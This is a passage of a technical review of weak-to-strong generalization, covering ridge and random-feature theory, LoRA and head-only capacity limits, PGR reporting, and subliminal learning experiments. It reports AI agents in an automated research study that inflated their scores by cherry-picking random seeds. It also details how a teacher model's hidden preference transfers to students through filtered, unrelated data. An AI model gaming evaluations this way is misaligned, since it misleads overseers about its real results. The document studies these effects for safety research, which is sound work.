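Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, study a setting in which the truth does lie in the prominent directions. Their networks have two layers. The bottom layer's weights are random and frozen, so training changes only the top layer, a linear head on random features. The supervisor has unlimited correct labels but too few of these features to express the truth, which is its only source of error. The student has unlimited features of the same kind and unlimited labels from the supervisor.

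The student has no weight penalty, but early stopping has a similar shrinking effect. After training for a time *t*, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−vt) of the supervisor's function in a direction of strength *v*. At t = 5, the share is 99% for a direction of strength 1 and 5% for one of strength 0.01. A student that trains to the end copies the supervisor completely. Because the supervisor lacks features, some of its error is in the weak directions, and a student that stops early enough does not learn most of this error.

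The improvement can be large. For one family of linear networks, Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is roughly proportional to the square of the supervisor's. In simulations of that family, a curve fitted to the results gives a student error of about 0.0026 when the supervisor's is 0.05. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, they prove that the student's error scales as the supervisor's error raised to a power of about 1.49, assuming that the features behave like normally distributed ones. In simulations, the power was 1.85. In each case, the researchers stopped training when the true error was lowest, which requires correct labels to identify.

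They also prove a lower limit on the student's error. If the truth has a mean square of 1 and the supervisor's error is *L*, then

student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4 ≥ ¾L²

The student's error is at least about 0.009 when the supervisor's error is 0.1, and at least 0.65 when the supervisor's error is 0.9, which is barely better than always answering 0.

A cruder version of the limit follows from the size of the supervisor's predictions. Because the supervisor is optimally trained, the mean square of its predictions is 1 − L. When its error L is 0.9, its predictions have a typical size of √0.1, or about 0.32, while the truth has a typical size of 1. Early stopping only shrinks the supervisor's predictions, so the student's are no larger. They must therefore be at least 0.68 away from the truth, which gives an error of at least 0.47. The cruder limit also holds for a chain of any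 length in which each student trains the next.

The limit doesn't depend on the student's features or on the stopping time. It applies whenever scaling down the supervisor's predictions would not make them more accurate and scaling down the student's predictions would not bring them closer to the supervisor's. It doesn't apply to the supervisor with too small a penalty in the worked case, because that supervisor's predictions are too large.

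### Faster improvement with more data

A ridge penalty can also change how quickly error falls as the number of labels, n, grows, which a scaling law describes with an exponent. If error falls as n^(−2/3), for instance, eight times as many labels cut it to a quarter. Earlier work on linear regression without a penalty found that training on a supervisor's labels could give a lower error than training on correct labels, but not a better exponent.

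In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that when a student and its supervisor both use ridge regression on random features, the student's error can fall with a better exponent than the supervisor's as n_t grows, where n_t is the number of correct labels the supervisor learns from. They let the number of features, the number of weak labels and both penalties scale as powers of n_t. They also assume that the strength of the directions and the size of the truth's components decay as power laws.

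As in Moniri and Hassani's theorem, whether a student can improve on its supervisor's exponent depends on how the supervisor is tuned. If the tuning is optimal, no student has a better exponent. If the supervisor's error comes mainly from fitted noise, a suitable student always does. In some of these cases, the supervisor's error doesn't fall as its data grows, yet the student's error falls at the minimax rate, the fastest that any method can guarantee for problems of that difficulty. The supervisor's labels contain a signal that becomes clearer with more data and noise that doesn't diminish, and the right penalty on the student's weights separates the two.

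A student can also improve the exponent when the supervisor's error comes mainly from missing part of the truth. Among other conditions, the student must have more features than the supervisor, and the truth must be sufficiently smooth. This improvement is possible even if the supervisor's own labels contained no noise, which goes beyond the correction that ridge provides in Moniri and Hassani's simpler model.

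Wu and colleagues add the penalty to the sum of the squared errors, not to their average, so each additional weak label makes the penalty relatively weaker. With a practically unlimited number of labels, the penalty has no effect, and the student can then improve on a noisy supervisor's exponent only if it has fewer features than the supervisor. A penalty added to the average error keeps its strength as labels are added. The same penalty value can therefore limit the student in a program that averages the errors but have almost no effect in one that sums them over many labels.

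Simulations agree with these rates. In one, the supervisor's error stays flat as the number of its labels grows, while a well-tuned student reaches the minimax rate. In another, the supervisor is optimally tuned and no student improves the exponent. Wu and colleagues found that their formula for the student's error closely matches experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. But the exponents describe how error changes as the number of labels becomes large, so a better exponent doesn't guarantee a lower error with a particular number of labels.

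### What the linear models leave out

In Moniri and Hassani's ridge model, the student and its supervisor have the same features, so the student is no stronger in the usual sense. It differs only in its penalty and its fresh inputs. Medvedev and colleagues give the student far more features than its supervisor, but these are random, while a language model's features come from pretraining on human text.

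The supervisors' errors in these models also come only from noisy labels, too few features or the wrong amount of shrinkage. No supervisor has learned from people who are consistently wrong about long prompts. Such an error would be in the training labels themselves, so more labels would only make the supervisor reproduce it more exactly. A suitable penalty on the supervisor would not remove it, and the student's penalty would reduce it only if that penalty shrank the directions containing the error more than those containing the truth.

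All three analyses use frozen features for their shrinkage results. Fine-tuning a whole language model changes the features, which can itself help the student. A distance penalty is the closest match to the ridge models, because the model's output is nearly linear in W − W₀ when the changes are small enough. Decaying the full weights towards zero has no counterpart in the ridge models, because it also shrinks the pretrained part.

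The theory predicts that the benefit of penalising the student depends on how the supervisor was trained, and an experiment on language models could check this. A researcher could train one supervisor until it has fitted the noise in a small labelled set and another with a well-chosen penalty, then vary the student's penalty for both. Burns and colleagues varied only the student's regularisation, so their null result doesn't settle whether regularising the student would have helped with an overfitted supervisor.

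## What the limit costs in capability

A limit that keeps a supervisor's errors out can also lower the best result the student could reach with correct labels. The student confined to the first axis avoided one error but lost part of the truth, and the most heavily penalised ridge student did worse than its supervisor. On a real task, two ceilings make this cost visible. The full ceiling is the performance of an unrestricted student trained on correct labels. The limited ceiling is the performance of a student trained on the same labels under the restriction. A student's distance from the full ceiling then has two parts:

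full ceiling − student = (full ceiling − limited ceiling) + (limited ceiling − student)

Limiting a student's capacity reduces its capability even if every label is right, and learning from weak labels also reduces it. The limit helps only if it reduces the loss from weak labels by more than the loss it causes.

### Heads and full fine-tuning with correct labels

When Burns and colleagues trained on correct labels, linear heads averaged 72% accuracy and full fine-tuning averaged 82%. Training only a head therefore lowers accuracy by about ten points on these language tasks, even without label errors. The heads used only the final activations, so the gap might be different at another layer.

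The researchers then combined the two methods. They fine-tuned the whole student on weak labels, froze it, and trained a new linear head on correct labels. This student averaged 78%, which closes 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%.

The new head had the same form as the one that reached 72% and also learned from correct labels, so its six extra points come from better features. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answer easier to read out with a linear formula, an improvement that a student with frozen layers does not get.

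However, the last step used correct labels, so 78% is not the accuracy a student can reach with a weak supervisor alone. The fine-tuned student, whose linear output layer was fitted to the weak labels, was noticeably less accurate. Better features therefore don't stop the output layer from learning the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues cite a related 2023 finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that a model fine-tuned on biased labels can give very biased answers while its features still represent the intended concept well.

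One suggestion is to fine-tune the student on weak labels first and then apply weak-to-strong methods that train only a head. But this fine-tuning may also make the supervisor's errors easier to read out, and a second head trained on weak labels could then copy those errors. The second head could be trained on trusted labels instead, but those labels could then no longer be used to test it.

### How PGR can hide the cost

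In this experiment, the ceiling is 72% for a student that trains only a head and 82% for a fully fine-tuned student. With labels from a hypothetical supervisor that is right 60% of the time, the head-only student would reach 69% and the fully fine-tuned student 73%.

| Student | Accuracy | PGR with the head's ceiling (72%) | PGR with the full ceiling (82%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 69% | 0.75 | 0.41 |
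| Full fine-tuning | 73% | 1.08 | 0.59 |

When each student is compared with its own ceiling, the head has a higher PGR than the fully fine-tuned student (0.75 against 0.59), although it is four points less accurate. The limit reduced the accuracy lost to weak labels by six points, from nine to three, but it lowered the ceiling by ten. Even with perfect labels, the head's PGR against the full ceiling could not exceed 12/22, or about 0.55.

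The limited ceiling can also be lower than the supervisor's score, which makes PGR meaningless. If the supervisor scores 74% and the limited ceiling is 72%, a head student that scores 70% has a PGR of (70 − 74)/(72 − 74) = 2, even though it does worse than its supervisor.

Giving the ceiling model the same treatment as the student sometimes makes the test stricter. Before training students on the preference data, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned them to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing them which replies people preferred. This step also improved models trained on correct labels, so they applied it to the ceiling model too. That raised the ceiling and made a good PGR harder to achieve, but PGR still improved by roughly 10–20%. A capacity limit usually lowers the ceiling, so applying it to the ceiling model makes a good PGR easier to achieve.

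Reports of a limited student's PGR should therefore give it relative to both ceilings, along with the accuracies. The limited ceiling shows how much the weak labels hurt this kind of student, and the full ceiling shows whether the limit was worth imposing. EleutherAI's probe results did not include the limited ceiling.

### Learning new features without losing old ones

A student that updates its features can learn things from its supervisor that a head on frozen features may be unable to express. But the same updates can damage what the student learned in pretraining. Moniri and Hassani study both effects in a model where the correct answer has two components:

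y = σ_e(x · β_e) + σ_h(x · β_h)

Here β_e and β_h are perpendicular directions in the input, and σ_e and σ_h are functions of how far the input lies along each. The first component is easy to learn and specific to the task, while the second is hard to learn but useful for many tasks. The paper's example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes vocabulary and grammar, the easy but specific part, and logical reasoning, the hard but general part.

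A component is called easy here if it correlates with a linear function of the input, as σ_e(z) = z does. The hard component, σ_h(z) = z² − 1, has no such correlation when z is normally distributed, because z and −z give the same value. The first step of gradient descent mostly learns linear correlations, so it learns the easy direction but not the hard one.

Both models are two-layer networks, and training changes only the first layer. The supervisor starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on correct labels. Its first layer then responds to the easy direction but hardly at all to the hard one. The student starts with the hard direction already in its first layer, as if from pretraining, and takes one step on the supervisor's labels. Moniri and Hassani prove that the student's first layer then responds to both directions, since it learns the easy one from the supervisor and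 keeps the hard one.

They also remark that too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the hard direction. These labels hardly depend on that direction, so a student that fits them closely has to ignore it. This remark isn't part of the theorem, which covers only a single step. The theorem also concerns which directions the first layer responds to, so it doesn't establish how accurate the student is.

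*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Song and Yun, 2025) follows training for longer, in a model where the student has not learned the hard part beforehand. Each input is like a simplified image with three patches. Two contain signals about the correct class, such as a dog's face or tail, and the third contains noise. Some signals are easy and others hard. The supervisor is a linear network that does no better than chance (50%) when an input has only hard signals. If 20% of inputs are like this and the supervisor gets all the others right, it is wrong on 10% of inputs overall.

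The student is a two-layer network that trains its first layer from random weights. It can learn the hard signals from inputs that contain both kinds, because the supervisor uses the easy signal to label those inputs correctly. It can then use the hard signals to answer questions on which the supervisor guesses. Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, the student's test error comes close to zero while it still disagrees with some of its training labels. In their experiments, test error rose almost to the supervisor's when they continued training until the student fitted all the labels, but they did not prove this rise.

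In both models, the student benefits from changing its features, and the danger comes from training too long. Early stopping would address this danger while sacrificing less capability than freezing the features, if someone can tell when to stop.

### Tasks that need new features

How much a head costs depends on whether the pretrained features already contain the answer in linear form. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) measures this for the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence. It compares a linear head on the frozen model with full fine-tuning, and uses a model with random weights as the baseline:

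readable share = (frozen − random) / (full − random)

A share near 1 means that a head achieves almost everything full fine-tuning does, so freezing the layers sacrifices little capability. A share near 0 means that training has to build the features the task needs. In the experiment by Burns and colleagues, guessing gives 50%. With that as the baseline, the average share across tasks is (72 − 50)/(82 − 50), or about 0.69, though the share on any one task may be quite different.

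A low share can also have a trivial cause, such as an unfamiliar input format. In the study of semantic roles, the inputs used a separator symbol in a way that did not appear in the language models' pretraining data. A completely frozen model might fail because it cannot parse this format, even if it encodes the sentence's meaning.

Sonar images are a clear case where a model needs new features. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026) trained models to find man-made objects among rocks and sediment on the seafloor. Their main model, a version of DINOv3 with about 300 million parameters, had learned from ordinary photographs, which look very different from sonar. They measured AUPRC, which summarises how well a detector finds targets without raising false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. They also counted each model's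 false alarms at the threshold where it found 85% of the targets.

| What training changes | AUPRC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 0.300 | 3,555 |
| Rank-4 adapter | 0.686 | 631 |
| Rank-64 adapter | 0.679 | 643 |
| All weights | 0.698 | 615 |

The head on frozen features did much worse than a small image network trained from scratch, which scored 0.563. Guessing would score about 0.006 because targets are so rare, so the readable share is only about 0.42. An adapter recovered almost all of the lost performance, even at rank 4, where it trained 0.26% as many weights as the model contains. Only rank 2 fell clearly behind, at 0.623. With three random seeds, rank 64 and full fine-tuning differed by 0.018 with a margin of error of 0.060, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for full fine-tuning.

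The researchers also trained adapters without using the labels as targets. The model learned to give similar features to altered copies of the same image, and labels served only to balance the batches. A linear head on the resulting features reached 0.635. Adapting the features to unlabelled data from the task before training a head on the weak labels may therefore avoid much of the capability loss from training only a head, without letting the weak labels change the layers. Burns and colleagues did something similar with their extra training on preference data, although they then fine-tuned the whole student. The head in the sonar experiment learned from correct labels, so the result shows that adapting the features this way can raise the best performance a head can reach, but not that the head would copy fewer errors from weak labels.

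### When adapters match full fine-tuning

Adapters usually lower the ceiling much less than a head does, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is fairly consistent about when they lower it at all. One important factor is how much information the training data contain relative to the adapter's size. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares full fine-tuning with adapters from rank 1 to rank 512, tuning the learning rate separately for each. On datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first but then fell behind, and the lowest ranks fell behind soonest.

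Baseten (2025), a company that trains and hosts models for customers, found a similar pattern on a clinical note-writing task. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning at every data size tested, while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples. Each example had about 1,000 tokens of output, for a total of about 30 million.

The best evidence on the size of the gap comes from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), a larger study by researchers at the same company. They trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four customer datasets, with 5,000 examples per run. An evaluator had checked every training answer and sent failures back for revision, so the labels were close to correct. Full fine-tuning matched or beat a rank-64 adapter on loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but the adapter typically achieved 98%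 of full fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model. Raising the rank helped up to about 64, and rank 32 was almost as good.

In these experiments, the loss also fell faster with model size under full fine-tuning than with adapters. An adapter could therefore limit capability more in larger students, which matters for weak-to-strong training because the student may be much larger than its supervisor. The gap in loss between the two methods was still small in the largest models O'Neill and colleagues tested, which have 80 and 235 billion parameters but use only some of them for each token.

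In 2024 experiments by Biderman and colleagues, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics when used to train Llama-2-7B, an older language model. Rank 256 closed the gap when the models learned from instructions, but not when they continued pretraining. The weight changes from full fine-tuning also had a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter.

Some reported gaps between adapters and full fine-tuning come from the learning rate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 400 million parameters to decide whether a user's prompt is safe. The task resembles those in weak-to-strong experiments because each of the 29,095 training examples has a single yes-or-no label, though here a person supplied it. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat a rank-16 adapter by two to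 three points. For one of the models, the researchers then searched for each method's best learning rate and repeated the comparison with 15 seeds. The adapter scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, well within the two-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent.

Most of this change came from the adapter, which gained 1.9 points at a quarter of its original learning rate, while full fine-tuning lost 0.6 points at its own new rate. A poorly chosen rate can also hurt full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues first trained their 80-billion-parameter model at too high a rate, and full fine-tuning matched the adapter only after they lowered it. Estimating either ceiling therefore requires its own learning-rate search. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* could reduce the compute needed for these searches, because it identifies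 a way of setting up adapters so that their best learning rate is also the best for full fine-tuning.

An adapter can also look less capable than it is because of where it is placed or how large the training batches are. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the other large matrices in each layer, even with about the same number of trainable weights. The sonar adapters changed only attention and still came close to full fine-tuning, so this disadvantage also depends on the task. Thinking Machines also found that performance fell more for adapters than for full fine-tuning when each training step used a large batch of examples. Raising the rank did not help, which suggests that the problem lies in how adapters train rather than in what they can express.

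Two students with equal scores may have learned different things. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, and the differences can affect behaviour outside the test set. In the safety experiment at conventional learning rates, the adapter trailed by two points on ordinary test prompts but by almost six on prompts designed to get past the classifier. A ceiling measured on one test set can therefore understate how much capability a limit removes elsewhere.

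Thinking Machines also found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from whether its answers earn a reward. It attributes this to how little information the rewards provide. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. If each attempt provides one bit, right or wrong, training supplies about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 3 million trainable numbers, far more than it needs to store that information.

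Ten thousand yes-or-no weak labels contain at most 10,000 bits, though labels given as probabilities can contain more. Even a rank-1 adapter has ample capacity for this much information, which helps explain why adapters lose so little capability on classification tasks. That capacity also lets an adapter learn the supervisor's errors.

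## When a tighter limit passes on more of the supervisor's bias

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that the most tightly limited students picked up one kind of bias most strongly, while students that could change all their weights hardly picked it up at all. This is the opposite of what we would expect if limiting an adapter's capacity kept it from learning the supervisor's errors.

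### Subliminal learning

The bias in these experiments is passed on through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (an instruction that precedes every conversation) telling it to love cats. The teacher then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student often names the cat as its favourite animal, even though it never sees the instruction.

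In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to love cats chose the cat in 91.1% of its answers. The rate was 2.9% for a student whose teacher had no such instruction and 3.1% for the untrained model, so training on numbers does not by itself cause the preference for cats.

Feng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, as both teacher and student. They trained the students on 25,800 number sequences and tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning. They asked each student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 20 times each. The fully fine-tuned student answered "cat" 3% of the time, compared with 87% for the student with a rank-1 adapter. Transfer of the cat preference fell almost steadily from rank 1 to rank 256, and transfer also fell with rank for teachers biased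 toward owls, dogs or dolphins.

Weight penalties had the same effect as a low rank. With only 10,000 sequences, students at ranks 128 and 256 barely acquired the preference until the researchers penalised the adapters' weights, using either weight decay (L2) or an L1 penalty, which shrinks every weight by a fixed amount at each step and so sets the small ones to zero. The table gives single runs. Its last column is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the update to a weight matrix.

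| Student | Names the cat | Effective directions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 8, no penalty | 62% | 4.3 |
| Rank 128, no penalty | 0% | 36.6 |
| Rank 128, L1 | 80% | 21.0 |
| Rank 128, L2 | 78% | 1.4 |
| Rank 256, L1 | 71% | 44.8 |
| Rank 256, L2 | 79% | 1.6 |

The L2 penalty reduced a large adapter to little more than one direction, as expected from a decay that acts on both thin matrices. The L1 students kept many directions and still preferred cats. But these penalties were much stronger than usual. The weakest L2 setting the researchers tried was 10, a thousand times the usual value, so the result is little evidence about default weight decay.

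More data also strengthened the bias. Feng and colleagues regard additional data as an implicit form of regularisation, because each new example rules out some of the ways to fit the others. With 500,000 different sequences, students at every rank they tested acquired the preference strongly, and so did the fully fine-tuned student. Repeating the same 10,000 sequences 40 times did not have this effect, and the high-rank students showed a weaker preference than they did after seeing 25,800 sequences twice. The 3% figure for full fine-tuning therefore holds only for a fairly small dataset. Leaving a student unrestricted gives no lasting protection if the biased supervisor keeps producing new data.

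### Filtered answers and selected preference pairs

The researchers looked for the same pattern in two settings with ordinary text. In phantom transfer, the teacher has a preference, such as one for Catholicism, and answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes the answers that refer to it. Students based on Gemma 3 4B acquired the preference more strongly with an adapter of any rank than with full fine-tuning, but the ranks differed less than they did with numbers. In one analysis, the share of answers naming Catholicism was 54% at rank 8, 26% at rank 256 and 14% with full fine-tuning. For some other targets, the share was roughly the same at every rank. A strong L2 penalty raised the rank-256 student's share to 52%, while penalties raised the fully fine-tuned student's share only to about 20%.

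The filter also missed some traces of the preference. About one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence", so these students may have learned it partly from the content of the answers.

The other setting, logit-linear selection, starts from existing pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The researchers keep the pairs for which an instruction to love owls most increases the model's preference for the better answer. They then train the student on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a setting called β controls how closely the student must stay to its original behaviour. Wherever the love of owls transferred, the student picked it up more strongly with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning, though rank again mattered less than with numbers.

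Tightening a limit can first increase a bias and then reduce it. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 put more owls into the students' stories. Raising it to 0.64 removed some or all of this increase and further improved the students' predictions of the preferred answer in pairs they had not yet trained on.

### The dispute over rank

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had drawn a different conclusion from similar experiments. They trained students on 10,000 sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The share of answers that mentioned cats was 10.7% at LoRA rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model. For several other animals, the peak came at a higher rank. Transfer thus rose and then fell as rank increased, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product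 of how people set up LoRA.

They had trained every rank at the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, with a scaling factor of 1, although smaller adapters need a higher learning rate with that factor. Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U at the shared learning rate and then tuned the learning rate for each rank. After tuning, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly, so their weaker transfer at the shared rate had come from undertraining. Tuning each rank separately had also changed the results of Ma's experiments with noisy labels, where it shrank the apparent benefit of a low rank.

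The two teams agree that high ranks and full fine-tuning transfer little from small datasets, but they disagree about what this means. The evidence better supports Feng and colleagues' interpretation. If full fine-tuning transfers the preference once there is enough data, the effect does not depend on LoRA.

Nief and colleagues' finding about system prompts still stands. Their rank-8 student mentioned cats in 39.0% of its answers with the system prompt it was trained on, but in only 2.6% with an empty one. Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt for training and testing, so their high figures may not hold under other prompts.

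Rank does not always matter, either. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of another model, Qwen3-VL, trained on 100,000 sequences. The average gain in the log-probability of the teacher's preferred answer was 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned students of a teacher with a preference for cats still produced cats more often than the original model did. This could be another case of more data reducing the differences between ranks, although the model and the measure also differ.

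Transfer also depends on how the teacher is given its bias. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) reports that an ordinary system prompt led to meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Transfer was stronger with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the teacher's activations. When Feng and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 sequences, transfer was flat from rank 1 to rank 256, and full fine-tuning also passed on the bias.

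### Why a limit might favour a bias

Feng and colleagues suggest that limits favour simple changes to the student, such as gaining a preference for cats. A student can fit the number sequences by memorising them, which takes a new adjustment for each sequence. It can also make one general change towards the teacher's preference for cats, which makes all the teacher's sequences slightly more likely. A limit makes it hard to make many separate adjustments, but the general change remains easy. Adding examples also favours the general change, because memorising them takes more adjustments while the same general change still helps fit them all.

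There is good evidence that the preference is simple in this sense. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a single steering vector reproduces much of what the teacher's instruction does, and that training gives the student a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the effect. When Feng and colleagues reduced a rank-8 student's update to the strongest direction in each matrix, the student's preference for owls fell only from 100% to 99%.

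The hypothesis also implies that a limit can be too tight for a more complicated trait to transfer, and some results fit this. In a small version of the experiment, the student learns to classify MNIST digits by imitating three extra outputs of a teacher network on noise images. Transfer rose with the student's rank, peaked between ranks 8 and 64, and then weakened. When the researchers restricted the teacher's own update to a given rank, the student's accuracy stopped rising near that rank. Telling ten digits apart seems to need around ten or more directions, and a rank-1 student has only one.

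Results for more complicated traits in language models are mixed. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French if the question contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French to 23.5% of questions with female names and to none of the others. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment, students picked up this behavior best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all with full fine-tuning. When the teacher's special skill was counting letters, ranks 1 to 128 did about equally well, and full fine-tuning passed on about half as much of the skill. Each of these tests used a single teacher, so the best rank may depend on the size of the teacher's adapter rather than the complexity of the trait.

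In a harder test by Dubiński and colleagues, the student picked up a simple trait from its teacher but not a complicated one. The teacher had learned to predict the four outputs of a small random neural network, and the student trained on text the teacher wrote that was unrelated to this task. The student learned to answer with four whole numbers every time, but its numbers were no better than guesses. It learned part of the task only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Even then, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's.

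The hypothesis is easy to fit to results after the fact because "simple" has no independent measure here. Whether a bias is simple also depends on what the pretrained model already represents. Blank and colleagues found that preferences for rabbits and frogs did not transfer, and attributed this to the model representing them weakly. But Feng and colleagues found that both transferred strongly at rank 1 with a tuned learning rate. A bias that fails to transfer under one set of training choices may therefore transfer under another.

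### How far this applies to weak supervisors

The results of the number experiments depend heavily on the teacher and student sharing a base model, whereas a weak supervisor is usually a smaller or different model, or a person. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, and the student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for Qwen students. Dubiński and colleagues found that letter counting did not transfer to a student with a different base model, which had an accuracy of 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. A person's biases are therefore unlikely to reach a model through hidden patterns in numbers.

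The bias is also a preference, and the student expresses it outside the task it trains on. A student with a preference for cats has not gotten any number sequence wrong, so error agreement on the training task would not reveal the preference. In weak-to-strong training, the mistakes are in the labels, so any student that can detect their pattern can learn them, whatever model the student comes from.

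The effect may also be smaller in practice than reported. For each rank, Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the most transfer, excluding students whose answers had become incoherent. Someone who didn't know about the bias would more likely choose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out data. Under that rule, transfer still fell as rank rose for cat and dolphin preferences, but owl and dog preferences hardly transferred at any rank. The choice of rule made little difference in phantom transfer.

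*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to supervision by labels. A neutral student wrote several number sequences for each prompt, and a judge biased towards a certain animal only marked which it preferred. Training on these choices moved the student towards the judge's favoured animal, and training on the reversed choices moved it away. The effect was weak for pandas, and the judge and student again shared a base model. The experiment shows that labels alone can pass on a hidden preference, but it didn't compare capacity limits.

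None of this shows that a limit makes ordinary weak-to-strong students copy more mistakes. In those students, a limit probably also removes complicated errors first, while simple ones may remain. It may even make a student rely more on a simple error by blocking other ways to fit the labels. A limit favors the correct answer in the same way if that answer is a simple change for the pretrained model. The letter-counting results suggest this, since students with adapters gained more of the useful skill than fully fine-tuned ones.

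An average over all errors can hide an increase in copied bias. Suppose a supervisor makes 100 errors on a test set, 80 of them scattered and 20 related to prompt length. An unrestricted student repeats 40 of the scattered errors and 15 of the length errors, while a limited student repeats 16 and 19. Error agreement falls from 55% to 35%, even though the limited student repeats more of the length errors.

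## Choosing the strength of the limit and testing whether it helped

The right strength for a limit depends on the supervisor's errors and on what the student already represents, so no single rank or penalty suits every task. Finding a good setting requires comparing several limits with unrestricted training and having some labels that did not come from the supervisor.

### The procedure

1. Split the data into four parts. The supervisor learns from one part, which has correct labels. It then labels two more, one for training the students and one for validation, which means checking them during training. The last part has trusted labels and stays out of training altogether. EleutherAI split its data this way. Burns and colleagues also kept related examples, such as several answers to one question, in the same part, so that a student did not train on near-copies of its test questions. Record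 the supervisor's answers on the trusted part too, because measuring error agreement requires them.
2. Train a student with no limit, one with only a linear head, several with adapters at widely spaced ranks (such as 1, 8, 64 and 256), and several with weight penalties. Raise the penalty by factors of ten until the student clearly fits the weak labels less well, since weaker penalties may have no effect at all. The best learning rate changes with the rank, so search for it separately under each limit. Keep two or three rates for the later steps, because the rate that fits the weak labels best may also produce the most copying.
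3. If there are enough correct labels, train a ceiling model under each limit and one with no limit. If there are not, a similar task with plenty of correct labels can give a rough idea of what each limit costs.
4. Repeat every run with several random seeds and compare the averages. If accuracy typically varies by 2 points from seed to seed, the average of five runs still has a standard error of about 0.9 points.
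5. Measure accuracy and error agreement on half of the trusted labels and choose a limit. Then test only the chosen student and the unrestricted one on the other half, and report those results.

The last step needs a second half because the best of many measured scores is usually higher than that student's true accuracy. Suppose twelve students each have a true accuracy of 80%. With 200 trusted labels, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the students' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the twelve will typically score almost 85%.

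Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an extreme form of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). At the AI company Anthropic, they ran AI agents that searched for better weak-to-strong methods and could submit predictions for scoring without limit. The agents inflated their scores with tricks such as cherry-picking random seeds. Capping the number of submissions prevented these tricks only when the cap was very low, about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

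The trusted labels should also cover some inputs that differ from the training data. Wen and colleagues trained their students to judge chat replies from two datasets and tested them on held-out replies from those datasets and on two other benchmarks. The test should not have a shortcut. On their mathematics task, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak labels or the student's knowledge.

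### Why weak labels pick the wrong student

The student should be chosen using trusted labels, because the one that best predicts the supervisor's answers on the validation part may have learned the supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A student that copies every answer agrees with the supervisor on all 100 questions but is right on only 70. A student that answers all 100 correctly agrees with the supervisor on only 70, so choosing by agreement would select the less accurate student.

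| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the supervisor's 70 right answers | 67 | 64 |
| Repeats the supervisor's 30 errors | 24 | 14 |
| Agreement with the weak labels | 91% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 80% |

Student A's agreement with the weak labels is 13 points higher, but its accuracy is 7 points lower. Matching the supervisor raises both agreement and accuracy when the supervisor is right, but each supervisor error that a student repeats raises its agreement by one question and lowers its accuracy by one.

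Validation on weak labels is still useful for finding students that have learned nothing, but not for much more. Student B disagrees with the supervisor on 22 questions. Its true accuracy would be 92% if every disagreement corrected an error, and 48% if every disagreement replaced a right answer with a wrong one. B's score on the weak labels would be the same in both cases.

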